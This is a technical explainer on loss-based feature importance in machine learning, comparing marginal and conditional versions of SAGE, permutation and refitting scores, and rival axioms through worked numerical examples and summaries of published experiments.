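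| Fall in risk from a feature when the other is known | 0 | 1 |
| Fall in risk from a feature when the other is unknown | 1 | 0 |
| Average of the two falls | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Interpretable Machine Learning's lecture slides *Shapley Additive Global Importance (SAGE)* add a third independent feature to the product, so the outcome is X1·X2 + X3 plus noise. X3 alone contributes as much as X1 and X2 together, but permutation importance ranks all three equally. Shuffling X1 already makes the product useless for prediction, so shuffling X2 as well doesn't raise the loss further. If all three features are +1 or −1, averaging each feature's contribution over the orders in which the features could become known gives 0.5 each to X1 and X2, and 1 to X3.

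### Shapley values of the reduction in risk

The average in the table's last row is the Shapley value for two features. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. In SAGE, the players are the features and the payoff is the reduction in risk:

v(S) = risk with no features known − risk with the features in S known

With no features known, the model predicts its average output for everyone. The SAGE value of feature i is then:

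φ_i = (1/d) · Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|)

Here d is the number of features, and the sum covers every set S that doesn't contain i, including the empty set. |S| is the size of S, and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets of that size. The formula averages the feature's contribution over all sets of the same size, then averages over the d possible sizes. This is the same as averaging over all the orders in which the features could become known.

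Covert and colleagues list five properties that only the Shapley value satisfies together:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the total reduction in risk.
- **Symmetry:** two features that contribute equally to every set get equal scores.
- **Dummy:** a feature that contributes nothing to any set scores 0.
- **Linearity:** if one payoff is a weighted sum of others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
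- **Monotonicity:** if a feature contributes at least as much to every set in one game as in another, its score in the first game is at least as high.

These properties constrain how the rule divides v, but not how v handles missing features. Under the conditional version, symmetry gives two exact copies of a feature equal scores however the function uses them, because they always carry the same information. Under the marginal version, their scores can differ. In the earlier family of perfect models, f = x1 + k·(x1 − x2) with identical features, conditional SAGE always gives each feature 0.5, while marginal SAGE gives 1 + k to X1 and −k to X2. When k is 10, the marginal scores are 11 and −10.

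Those scores are less extreme than the marginal leave-one-out scores of 121 and 100, and they add up to the correct total of 1. But X2 gets a negative score even though the model never makes an error. Under the conditional version, no feature of an optimal model can have a negative SAGE value if the loss is squared error or cross entropy. With cross entropy, a feature's SAGE value in such a model is a weighted average of the conditional mutual information between the feature and the outcome, over all the sets of features that might already be known.

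Neither version depends on a feature's units. Covert and colleagues point out that replacing gene counts with their logarithms leaves the scores unchanged if the model converts the logarithms back to counts before using them.

### The running example completed

In the running example, X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.8, the outcome is X1 plus noise, and the model is f = x1. The reduction in risk for each set of known features is:

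| Known features | Conditional version | Marginal version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 |
| X1 only | 1 | 1 |
| X2 only | 0.64 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under the conditional version, X1 reduces the risk by 1 if it becomes known first and by 0.36 if it becomes known second, for an average of 0.68. X2 reduces it by 0.64 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes second, for an average of 0.32. Under the marginal version, X1 scores 1 and X2 scores 0.

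The marginal and conditional versions differ on the importance of X2, which the model doesn't use, only because their losses differ in the row where X2 is the only known feature. The leave-one-out importance of X2 is the same in both versions, because it compares the last row with the row where only X1 is known, and the losses in those rows are the same in both versions.

The disagreement grows with the correlation:

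| Correlation | Conditional leave-one-out, X1 | Conditional SAGE, X1 | Conditional SAGE, X2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Marginal SAGE gives 1 to X1 and 0 to X2 in every row.

The lecture slides describe a longer chain. X1 is random noise, X2 is X1 plus new noise, X3 is X2 plus new noise, and the outcome is X3 plus noise. Each noise term has a variance of 1. Their fitted model put nearly all its weight on X3, and the optimal model uses nothing else. For the optimal model, the scores are:

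| | X1 | X2 | X3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional SAGE | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.83 |
| Marginal SAGE | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Conditional SAGE gives more credit to X2 than to X1 because X2 is the better guide to X3 when X3 is missing.

### The sampling algorithm

Thirty features have over a billion subsets, so computing SAGE exactly is rarely practical. Covert and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

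1. Pick a random case from the data and put the features in a random order.
2. Start with the model's average prediction and compute its loss for this case.
3. Reveal the first feature. Draw m sets of replacement values for the features that are still missing, average the m predictions and compute the new loss. Credit the feature with the fall in loss.
4. Reveal the remaining features one at a time in the same way.
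5. Repeat with n random cases and orders, and average each feature's credits.

In one case from the running example, x1 = 1, x2 = 0.5 and the outcome is 1.2. The average prediction is 0, so the loss starts at 1.44. Suppose X2 comes first in the order. With many conditional draws, revealing X2 changes the prediction to 0.4 and lowers the loss to 0.64, so X2 gets 0.80 of credit. Revealing X1 then changes the prediction to 1 and lowers the loss to 0.04, so X1 gets 0.60. With marginal draws, revealing X2 leaves the prediction at 0, and X1 gets the whole 1.40.

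Random orders produce the weights in the formula because the number of features that come before feature i is equally likely to be anything from 0 to d − 1, and every set of a given size is equally likely. Covert and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the correct conditional values as n, m and the dataset grow, if the replacement values come from the correct conditional distribution. The sampling variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n. They suggest stopping when the largest standard error falls below a small fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

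Using too few draws in step 3 biases the scores, however large n is. Noise in a partly informed prediction raises its loss, so features early in the order get too little credit and later ones get too much. With a single conditional draw, X2 in the running example would score 0.14 instead of 0.32. With a single marginal draw, it would score −0.5 instead of 0, even though the model doesn't use it. The bias is proportional to 1/m, so with 512 marginal draws the score would be about −0.001.

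### The SAGE experiments

Covert and colleagues tested SAGE on five datasets:

| Data | Features | Cases | Model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank marketing calls | 16 | 45,211 | Boosted trees |
| Bicycle rentals | 12 | 10,886 | Boosted trees |
| German credit records | 20 | 1,000 | Boosted trees |
| Breast cancer subtypes | 50 genes | 556 | Logistic regression |
| Handwritten digits | 784 pixels | 70,000 | Neural network |

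Boosted trees are decision trees trained in sequence, each to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

The main test relied on another property of Shapley values. Adding up the scores of the features in a set gives an estimate of that set's predictive power, and SAGE values are the scores that make these estimates most accurate under a particular weighting of the sets. The researchers drew 5,000 random sets of features for each dataset (1,500 for the digits) and trained a new model on each set. They then correlated the total score of each set with the performance of its model:

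| Method | Bank | Bicycles | Credit | Breast cancer | Digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAGE | 0.9937 | 0.9815 | 0.9565 | 0.8611 | 0.4868 |
| Permutation importance | 0.9918 | 0.9798 | 0.9571 | 0.8581 | 0.4855 |
| Models trained on one feature | 0.9666 | 0.9587 | 0.9542 | 0.8718 | 0.4865 |
| Refitting without one feature | 0.9779 | 0.9651 | 0.2621 | −0.0371 | −0.4536 |

SAGE had the highest correlation on three datasets and was close to it on the other two, but its lead over permutation importance was never more than 0.003. The feature sets also ranged from very few features to nearly all of them. Larger sets have higher total scores and usually produce better models, so even a method that gave every feature the same score would do fairly well. The test is better evidence against scoring each feature by refitting the model without it. Removing one pixel from an image makes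 almost no difference to a retrained network, so those scores are mostly training noise.

A second test on the digits used the rankings to select pixels. Networks trained on the pixels that SAGE ranked highest were more accurate than those trained on the top pixels of any other method. Models trained on a single feature were best at identifying useless pixels, though SAGE also did well.

The breast cancer data combined genes known to be linked to the disease with randomly chosen ones. The known genes received the highest SAGE values, led by BCL11A, which is linked to an aggressive form of the disease. This ranking agrees with earlier biological findings but can't show whether the sizes of the scores are right.

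All these experiments drew missing values from the marginal distribution, although Covert and colleagues prefer the conditional one. Marginal sampling can produce unrealistic inputs, which they call undesirable, and they encourage work that makes the approximation unnecessary. The retrained models in the main test estimate the predictive value of each set of features in the population, which is the conditional version's target for an optimal model. The test therefore shows that marginal scores can approximate that target reasonably well on some datasets, but it doesn't compare the two versions of SAGE.

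Marginal sampling is less of a compromise for the earlier corrupted-feature tests on the bank data. Recording call length in the wrong units changes only that input, which is the kind of change the marginal version represents.

### Scores for a single case

The same method can explain the loss on one case. For a case with feature values x and outcome y, let v(S) be the loss of the average prediction minus the loss of the prediction from x_S. The Shapley values of v divide the case's reduction in loss among its features. Because Shapley values are linear in v, averaging them over the population gives the SAGE values.

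In the case above, under the conditional version, X2 gets a credit of 0.80 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second. Its single-case score is the average, 0.40, and X1 scores 1.00. Suppose another case has the same x1 and outcome but x2 = −1. When only X2 is known, the conditional version predicts −0.8, and the loss rises from 1.44 to 4.00. X1 then scores 2.68 and X2 scores −1.28. Knowing X2 makes the prediction worse here, although it helps on average. The marginal scores are 1.40 for X1 and 0 for X2 in both cases.

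Covert and colleagues note that earlier work had already averaged such scores to measure a feature's importance across the population. But computing an accurate score for every case and then averaging took 100 to 10,000 times as many model evaluations as estimating SAGE directly, so the extra computation is worthwhile only for someone who also needs the individual scores.

Wang, Katta and colleagues (2026), in *LUCID*, propose a single-case score based on conditional shuffling. It replaces one feature with draws from its distribution given the case's other features and averages the loss between the new predictions and the original one. Under squared error, this splits into two parts:

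LUCID = variance of the new predictions + (original prediction − average new prediction)²

The first part, dispersion, is large when plausible values of the feature lead to very different predictions. The second, displacement, is large when the feature's actual value leads to an unusual prediction. In the running example, the dispersion for X1 is always 0.36. In the case with x2 = 0.5, the displacement is also 0.36, for a total of 0.72. In the case with x2 = −1, a value of 1 for X1 is surprising, so the displacement is 3.24 and the total is 3.60. X2 always scores 0.

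Averaged over the population, the two parts are equal, so their sum is twice either one. This is the doubling found earlier for conditional shuffling. In a single case, however, the two parts can differ widely. Wang and colleagues warn that LUCID and single-case leave-one-out importance, which is the displacement alone, can rank features differently even when their population averages differ only by a factor of two.

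Single-case scores also need better estimates of the conditional distribution than population scores do. Estimates that are too high for some cases and too low for others can cancel in an average, but each error still distorts the score for its own case. Wang and colleagues use a method, based on many small decision trees, that lets the spread and shape of a feature's distribution vary with the other features. The method also produces an interval for each case's score.

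Like leave-one-out importance, LUCID gives low scores to features that can replace each other. For example, knowing the season narrows down the temperature, and vice versa, so both may score close to zero in a model that uses them. Wang and colleagues recommend also scoring such features as a group, by drawing new values for all of them together given only the features outside the group. The group's score need not equal the sum of the individual scores.

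In its main form, LUCID uses a loss function to compare predictions with the model's original prediction rather than with the outcome. It therefore measures how much a feature moves the prediction. In the earlier harmful-feature example, where the outcome is X1 and the model predicts x1 + x2, both features have an average LUCID score of 2, although X2 only adds error. An analyst who wants to know why one prediction was wrong needs the Shapley values of the loss for that case.

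### Objections to dividing a total

The efficiency axiom requires the scores to add up to the total reduction in risk. Reyero Lobo and colleagues cite *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* for the objection that this constraint can distort importance when features are correlated or interact. In the product example, for instance, neither feature has any value without the other, so each feature's share of 0.5 comes from the symmetry axiom, not from any fact about the features.

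The shares also depend on which features the analyst lists. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations* shows this for output-based attribution by adding an exact copy of one feature. The same happens when loss is attributed. In the product example, suppose X3 is a copy of X2. Under conditional SAGE, the score of X1 rises from 0.5 to 0.67, and X2 and X3 get 0.17 each. Together, X2 and X3 score 0.33, whereas X2 alone scored 0.5, although the copy adds no information.

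Copies of a feature the model doesn't use can also reduce the conditional SAGE value of a feature it does use. In the running example, the model doesn't use X2, but adding one copy of it lowers X1's value from 0.68 to 0.57. With ten copies in all, counting the original, X1's value would be 0.42, and with more it would approach 0.36, its leave-one-out importance. The marginal SAGE value of X1 is 1 however many copies there are. An analyst who uses the conditional version should therefore decide which columns count as separate features before computing any scores.

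Another objection is that one score per feature can't distinguish overlap from interaction. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) compares two outcomes. The first is X1 + X2, where the features are independent and have variance 1. The second is X1 + X2 + √6·X1·X2, where the features are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5. In both cases, each feature alone explains half the variance of the outcome, and the two together explain all of it. This happens in the second case because the gain from the interaction exactly offsets the loss from the overlap. Every method that relies only on these proportions will therefore give the same relative scores in both cases, although the features interact only in the second.

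Their remedy is to report the components separately. In the running example, X1 explains a variance of 1 on its own, and its overlap with X2 takes away 0.64, so its leave-one-out score is 0.36. In the product example, each feature explains 0 on its own, and the interaction adds 1. They also apply the method to house prices. Longitude and latitude are of limited use alone but predict well together, while proximity to the ocean is useful alone but replaceable by the other two, a difference that a single score would hide.

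### Rival axioms

Some researchers reject Shapley's axioms and propose others. Reyero Lobo and colleagues describe three from Verdinelli and Wasserman, who argue that correlation should not reduce a feature's importance. The first requires a feature's score to be zero exactly when the best prediction doesn't depend on that feature. The second requires the score to stay the same if the feature becomes independent of the others while the relation between the features and the outcome stays fixed. The third requires a feature's score in a linear model to equal its squared weight.

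In the running example, these axioms require scores of 1 and 0 at any correlation. The marginal version gives those scores, both for leave-one-out importance with averaged predictions and for SAGE. But the axioms conflict with efficiency. If the outcome is X1 + X2 plus noise and the correlation is 0.8, the optimal model reduces the risk by 3.6. Both versions of SAGE give each feature half of this, 1.8, while the linear axiom gives each only 1. The remaining 1.6 comes from the correlation between the features, and the axioms assign it to neither.

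Verdinelli and Wasserman's measure divides a feature's conditional leave-one-out importance by the variance that remains in the feature once the others are known. In theory, this removes the effect of correlation. For X1 in the running example, the measure is 0.36/0.36 = 1. But it becomes hard to estimate when correlation is strong. With a correlation of 0.99, it is 0.02/0.02, so a small error in either estimate changes the result a lot. For exact copies it is 0/0, which is undefined.

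Reyero Lobo and colleagues think that insensitivity to correlation is desirable for some purposes but not all. Their single "minimal axiom" requires a score of zero exactly when the feature adds no information about the outcome once all the others are known. Conditional SAGE violates this axiom in the running example, where X2 adds no information once X1 is known but still scores 0.32. Reyero Lobo and colleagues show the same problem with two normally distributed features whose correlation is 0.6 and an outcome that depends only on the first. SAGE gave the second feature a positive score, and its exact share would be 18% of the total.

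They also ran at least 50 simulations with ten correlated features, five of which affected the outcome:

Y = X0 + 2·X1 − X4² + X7·X8

The simulations, each with 5,000 cases, compared 12 importance measures on a relevant feature and an irrelevant one, using boosted trees. Only conditional SAGE and two measures of how well a feature predicts on its own gave the irrelevant feature a clearly positive score. Permutation importance and marginal SAGE scored it at about zero. Results were similar with random forests, neural networks and another type of model.

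The irrelevant feature in that test is correlated with relevant ones, so conditional SAGE gave it the credit its definition requires.

The researchers then scored the year, which they argue is unimportant, in a set of bicycle rental records. The same three measures gave it a positive score, and the others gave it about zero. Zero here means that the year adds nothing once the other features are known, but rentals may still have differed between years. In the version of these data that Ewald and colleagues used, another feature counts the days since the records began, which determines the year exactly. Reyero Lobo and colleagues accept that the year might matter in some way that every model missed, so they repeated the test with an artificial irrelevant feature correlated with the real ones and got the same results.

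### Does marginal SAGE pass the minimal axiom?

Marginal SAGE meets only one of the two requirements in Reyero Lobo and colleagues' axiom, though they state that it satisfies the axiom. It gives zero to a feature that adds nothing to the others, because under their assumptions about noise the optimal model doesn't use such a feature. But the axiom also requires a nonzero score for every feature that does add information, and a small example shows that marginal SAGE can give such a feature zero.

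Suppose the outcome is X2 − 0.8·X1 plus noise, the features have a correlation of 0.8, and the model is optimal. Under the conditional version, withholding X1 raises the risk by 0.23. Under the marginal version, revealing X1 before X2 raises the risk by 0.64, and revealing it after X2 lowers the risk by 0.64. These changes average to exactly 0, so marginal SAGE assigns X1 an importance of 0 even though the model depends on it. Conditional SAGE assigns it 0.12.

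The two versions of SAGE therefore fail different halves of the axiom. For an optimal model under squared error, a conditional SAGE value of zero guarantees that the model can do without the feature, but a feature the model doesn't need can still get a positive value. A nonzero marginal SAGE value means that the model uses the feature, but exact cancellation can also give a feature it uses a value of zero. This will be rare in practice, though near cancellation could still make a useful feature look unimportant.

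### Sharing credit on purpose

Supporters of conditional SAGE can reject the minimal axiom, because sharing credit among informative substitutes may be the aim. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, give an example in which the outcome is Z·W plus noise, with Z and W independent, and a third feature, Q, is a proxy for Z. With a correlation of 0.8 between Z and Q, the scores for an optimal model are:

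| | Z | W | Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictive power alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional leave-one-out | 0.36 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional SAGE | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.11 |

Q gets its credit because it helps predict the product when W is known and Z isn't. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen conclude that giving a proxy a share of the credit "is not an error". The share measures something different from what the proxy adds to the full set of features.

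The case for sharing is clearest when features are exact copies. Neither of two copies adds anything to the other, so both meet the minimal axiom's condition for a score of zero, but an analyst who dropped both would lose all their information. Reyero Lobo and colleagues avoid this by assuming that no feature is an exact function of the others, and they suggest first removing repeated features or choosing one to represent the group. That assumption doesn't help with features that are almost copies. If two thermometers have a correlation of 0.99 and the outcome is the first one's reading, conditional leave-one-out importance gives them 0.02 and 0, while conditional SAGE gives them 0.51 and 0.49. The leave-one-out scores show that having both thermometers adds very little, and the SAGE scores show that either one would be a good predictor.

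## Choosing between the two versions

Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict how ill each patient will be tomorrow. Let X1 be the reading from a bedside sensor and X2 a cheaper measurement. As in the running example, X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.8, the outcome is X1 plus noise, and the model is f = x1.

The sensor might fail without anyone noticing, so that the unchanged model receives readings from unrelated patients. The model doesn't use X2, so nothing corrects the false readings, and the risk rises by 2, the score from ordinary shuffling. Or the hospital might stop buying the sensor and train a new model on the cheaper measurement. The new model would predict 0.8·x2, and the risk would rise by 0.36, the score from refitting and from the conditional version.

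A purchasing manager who relied on the first figure would overstate the sensor's worth more than fivefold, and an engineer who relied on the second to decide how often to test the sensor would understate the danger by the same factor. If the software detected a failure and substituted an estimate based on X2, the failure would raise the loss by 0.36 instead of 2, so detecting it would reduce the loss by 1.64 for as long as the sensor was broken.

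### What would happen to the missing value

Both versions measure how much the model's expected loss rises when the feature is unknown. The expected loss with the feature known is the same in each, so the versions can differ only in the expected loss without it. That loss depends on what replaces the missing value and on which function then makes the prediction. An analyst with a particular situation in mind should therefore use the restricted model that would make the predictions there.

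| What would happen to the sensor reading | Matching score | Rise in risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The program receives readings from unrelated patients | Ordinary shuffling | 2 |
| The software enters the average reading | Marginal version, averaging first | 1 |
| The software enters a random value that is plausible given X2 | Conditional shuffling | 0.72 |
| The software enters its best estimate given X2 | Conditional version, averaging first | 0.36 |
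| The hospital drops the sensor and retrains | Refitting | 0.36 |

The second and fourth rows rely on the model being linear, and the last two rows agree because the model is optimal. Real models are rarely optimal, so a hospital that plans to retrain should refit if it can. If one power supply feeds several sensors, the analyst should withhold all their readings together, because their separate scores may not sum to the score for the group.

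The rule is harder to apply when no value will go missing, as when a researcher wants to know which blood markers carry information about a disease. The researcher can imagine a colleague who lacks one marker but knows the others and how they are related, which leads to the conditional version. But the researcher has to decide what this colleague knows, and the scores depend on that choice.

### The experiments behind the slogans

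Chen and colleagues proposed a similar rule for output-based attributions when they introduced the slogans "true to the model" and "true to the data". In all their experiments, they attributed the outputs of linear models, so their results are only indirect evidence about loss.

For a linear model, the marginal attribution is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average, but the conditional one requires the average of the missing features given every possible set of known ones. Chen and colleagues assumed jointly normal features and arranged the calculation so that the part that grows exponentially with the number of features runs only once for all cases.

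One simulation by Chen and colleagues used a model with weights of 1, 2 and 3, and a case in which every feature was 1 above its average. With independent features, both versions give attributions of 1, 2 and 3. If the second and third features have a correlation of 0.8, the conditional attributions become 1, 2.4 and 2.6, while the marginal ones don't change. Chen and colleagues also found that stronger correlation made the sampled conditional estimates converge more slowly.

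Chen and colleagues' first example with real data used American health survey records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. The marginal version gave body mass index no credit. The conditional version gave it credit because it is correlated with features the model uses, and the other features became relatively less important. Chen and colleagues suggest that such scores could reveal a model's hidden dependence on a sensitive attribute, but note that a simple correlation analysis could too. Among loss-based scores, conditional SAGE could also credit body mass index, but leave-one-out importance couldn't.

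### The loan test

The second example used data from LendingClub, an online lender. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default, then ranked each applicant's features by their marginal attributions and, separately, by their conditional ones. They reset up to ten features to their averages, one at a time in ranked order, and recorded how far the predicted log odds of default had fallen after each reset. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal rankings than with the conditional ones.

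The marginal version was almost certain to win this test. A logistic regression is linear in the log odds, so resetting a feature to its average lowers the log odds by exactly that feature's marginal attribution. The total fall after any number of resets is the sum of those features' marginal attributions, so no order lowers the log odds faster than resetting the features with the largest attributions first. Chen and colleagues give much the same explanation for their result.

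Suppose x1 in the running example is an applicant's log odds of default. For an applicant with x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, the marginal attributions to X1 and X2 are 1 and 0, while the conditional ones are 0.2 and 0.8. An applicant who followed the conditional ranking would change X2 first, which would not change their log odds of default.

The marginal version is the right choice for someone who can change only one entry on a form, but this follows from the question and didn't need an experiment. Real applicants often can't change one feature alone, since paying off a credit card, for example, may change several at once. The test also measured only the predicted risk, and lowering that prediction doesn't make an applicant more likely to repay.

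A test based on loss would have the same problem. Such a test would reset one feature to its average and record the rise in risk. For a linear model under squared error, that rise is the marginal version of leave-one-out importance, so the test would compare that version with itself.

### The gene test

In the third example, the aim was to learn about the population. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, chose 40 at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They trained a Lasso model, a linear model that penalises the absolute sizes of its weights. A Lasso tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and give the others a weight of zero. When the researchers ranked the genes by the average size of their attributions, the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 causal genes than the marginal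 one at each position in the list.

The setup did less to guarantee this result. Suppose the outcome depends on X1, but a Lasso selects the correlated X2 instead and predicts x2. The marginal version gives X1 no credit. With a correlation of 0.8, the conditional version gives it 0.4·x1, which ranks it above all the genes unrelated to the outcome. But if the Lasso correctly selects X1, the conditional version gives the same kind of credit to X2, which has no effect. Sharing credit therefore helps when the model often selects the wrong member of a correlated group, but it could do harm when the model usually selects the right one. One dataset with a simulated outcome can't show which case is more common.

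Chen and colleagues also tried an Elastic Net, which adds a penalty on the squared weights and so spreads weight across correlated features. Marginal attributions of the Elastic Net recovered more causal genes than those of the Lasso, and did about as well as the Lasso's conditional attributions. Preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a 2018 laptop, while tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds.

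The same substitution can work for loss. In the earlier example of exact copies, replacing the model x1 with (x1 + x2)/2 changes the marginal SAGE values from 1 and 0 to the conditional ones, 0.5 each. But averaging the features makes the model less accurate when they are not exact copies. At a correlation of 0.8, it would add 0.1 to the risk. The substitution also changes the model, so it doesn't help an auditor who has to assess the one already in use. Chen and colleagues leave open which approach is better, or even feasible, for models that aren't linear.

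### What a score implies about the population

Ewald and colleagues work out what an analyst can infer from each loss-based score. They separate three questions, and no score can settle more than one of them. A doctor studying a blood marker, for example, might ask whether it is associated with the disease at all, whether it adds information beyond all the other markers, or whether it adds information beyond a chosen set of them.

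| Score | What a nonzero value implies | What the inference assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary shuffling | The feature is associated with the outcome | Among cases with the same outcome, it is independent of the other features |
| One feature known against none, marginal version | The feature is associated with the outcome | An optimal model, and independence from the other features |
| One feature known against none, conditional version | The feature is associated with the outcome | An optimal model |
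| Conditional shuffling | The feature adds information to all the others | Nothing about the model |
| Refitting | The feature adds information to all the others | Optimal models with and without the feature |
| Conditional SAGE | The feature adds information to at least one set of others | An optimal model |

"Optimal" here means optimal under squared error or cross entropy. Conditional shuffling needs the fewest assumptions because its replacement values keep every relation except the one between the feature and the outcome given the other features. If that relation doesn't exist, the replacement doesn't change the expected loss, however bad the model is. The inference still needs replacement values from the correct distribution, which an analyst can only estimate.

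For marginal SAGE, Ewald and colleagues could give no clear guidance.

A score of zero implies much less, because the model may have missed an association, or learning the association may not reduce squared error. For the scores in the table that use the conditional version or refitting, zero implies no association only if the model is optimal under cross entropy. For the marginal scores, their independence assumptions must also hold.

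Ordinary shuffling is unreliable here, as a small example shows. Suppose X1 and X2 are exact copies, unrelated to the outcome, and the model is x1 − x2. The model always predicts 0, and its risk is 1. Shuffling X1 raises the risk to 3, so X1 gets a score of 2 although it carries no information about the outcome.

Ewald and colleagues found a similar result in a simulation with five features and 10,000 cases. X2 was X1 plus a tiny amount of noise, and both were independent of the outcome. A linear model with interactions explained 99.7% of the variance in the test cases, but it contained the term 0.36·x1 − 0.36·x2. Its two parts cancel on unshuffled data. Shuffling either feature breaks the cancellation, and this term alone then adds about 0.26 to a risk of 0.01. Both features therefore scored as relevant under shuffling, even though the model was nearly perfect.

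According to the conditional scores and refitting, only X5 added information beyond that in the other features. This is only approximately correct, although Ewald and colleagues treat it as the correct answer. In their simulation, the outcome is X4 + X5 + X4·X5 plus noise, and X3 is a close but imperfect substitute for X4. By calculation, withholding X4 from an optimal model would triple the risk, from 0.01 to 0.03. That rise is only about 1% of the importance of X5, so it is nearly invisible in a chart that scales every score to the largest. An analyst should therefore look at the size of a score in units of risk as well as its rank.

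Ewald and colleagues also describe a way to make scores depend less on one model, which is to score every model in a class that predicts about equally well and report the range. This helps the marginal version only if the class is restrictive, because the marginal scores had no upper limit in the earlier family of perfect models.

### Conditioning on some of the other features

An analyst can also condition on only some of the other features, using relative feature importance, an intermediate method from König and colleagues. Under the sensor rule, this is the right score when missing values are filled in from only those features. If the hospital's software used only each patient's age and sex to fill in missing sensor readings, the resulting rise in loss would be the sensor's importance relative to age and sex.

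The method can also trace how information reaches the predictions. In one simulation, X1 influences X2, which influences X3, and X1 also influences X4. The outcome is X3 + X4 plus noise, and the fitted model uses only X3 and X4. The noise levels that König and colleagues give imply these scores:

| Variables used to draw the replacement | Importance of X3 | Importance of X4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.18 | 4 |
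| X1 | 2.18 | 2 |
| X2 | 0.18 | 3 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.18 | 2 |

Suppose X1 is a protected attribute such as sex, and X2 is a legitimate reason for treating people differently. Conditioning on X1 as well as X2 leaves the score of X3 unchanged, so X1 reaches X3 only through X2. The score of X4 falls from 3 to 2, so X1 also reaches the predictions through X4, without going through X2. König and colleagues found this pattern in their simulation. X1 always scores zero because the model doesn't use it.

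Like ordinary shuffling, relative importance can produce unrealistic inputs, because it breaks the feature's relations with every variable outside the chosen set. Ewald and colleagues show that a nonzero score does not imply that the feature adds information to the set unless the feature is independent of the remaining features given the set and the outcome. A doctor who wants to know what a marker adds to age and sex can avoid this assumption by training one model on age and sex and another on age, sex and the marker, then comparing their expected losses. The comparison shows what the marker adds only if both models are optimal.

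### How much the choice changes in practice

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) compares marginal and conditional rankings on six real datasets. Oh replaced one feature at a time in a random forest's input and measured the change in the output. For the conditional version, the replacements came from the training cases closest to the explained case on the two features most correlated with the replaced feature. Oh measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of feature pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

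| Dataset | Agreement, 20 nearest cases | Agreement, 200 nearest cases | Overlap of top three, 20 nearest cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical insurance | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Diabetes | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Bicycle rentals | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Adult income | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Wine quality | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| California housing | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

A tau of 0.47 means that the rankings agree on about 73% of pairs, and 0.82 means 91%. The largest changes affected strongly correlated features, such as latitude and longitude in the housing data. Agreement rises with the number of neighbours because a larger neighbourhood looks more like the whole dataset. The bicycle model had only 584 training cases, so 200 neighbours made up about a third of them. The comparison covers 20 cases per dataset and uses model outputs rather than loss, so it doesn't show how far loss-based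 rankings would differ, but it does show that the choice of version can change which three features rank highest. Oh recommends reporting both versions when features are strongly correlated.

One could try to choose between the versions by testing which explanations help users most. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested eight kinds of Shapley attribution on 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. Across 3,735 case reviews, participants used the same display with different attributions or with none. In each review, they decided whether the case was risky, and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation. The table gives odds ratios with standard errors. A ratio of 1.5 means that the odds of a higher rating, or of a correct decision, were 1.5 times those in the comparison.

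| Version | Clarity, against the average explanation | Confidence, against no explanation | Correct decisions, against no explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal | 1.18 ± 0.14 | 1.11 ± 0.14 | 0.76 ± 0.14 |
| Product of marginals | 1.52 ± 0.19 | 1.20 ± 0.16 | 1.19 ± 0.23 |
| Conditional | 1.23 ± 0.14 | 1.58 ± 0.20 | 0.99 ± 0.19 |

The marginal and conditional versions were about equally clear. The product of marginals, which ignores all correlations, was clearer than both. No version reliably improved decisions, but the conditional version made people markedly more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that such explanations may encourage people to trust a model too much.

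The conditional version was at some disadvantage. The researchers trained a network to approximate the attributions quickly, and it identified the correct top feature in 80% of cases for the marginal version but only 63% for the conditional one. Better conditional attributions might have had a different effect, but these results don't support choosing a version because people like it. The analysts also saw attributions of the model's output rather than its loss, because a loss-based score requires the outcome they were trying to judge.

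### Rival answers or different questions?

Some researchers treat the two versions as competing. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is the correct way to attribute an output, because a program's inputs cause its output. Borgonovo and colleagues reject unrestricted shuffling as flawed. Chen and colleagues mention a third view, that having two versions is an irreconcilable problem for Shapley attributions in general.

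Defining importance by loss gives this view some support. "The rise in loss when a feature's value is unknown" sounds like a single quantity, so if two procedures give 0.36 and 1, at least one of them seems to be wrong.

Chen et al. and Oh instead hold that the two versions answer different questions. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) develop this view furthest in *Null importance*, by defining what it means for a feature to have no importance. A feature could be unimportant because changing it never changes the function's output, because it adds no information beyond the other features, or because the best model in some class does equally well without it. The three authors say these definitions address different scientific questions and are not competing estimates of one quantity.

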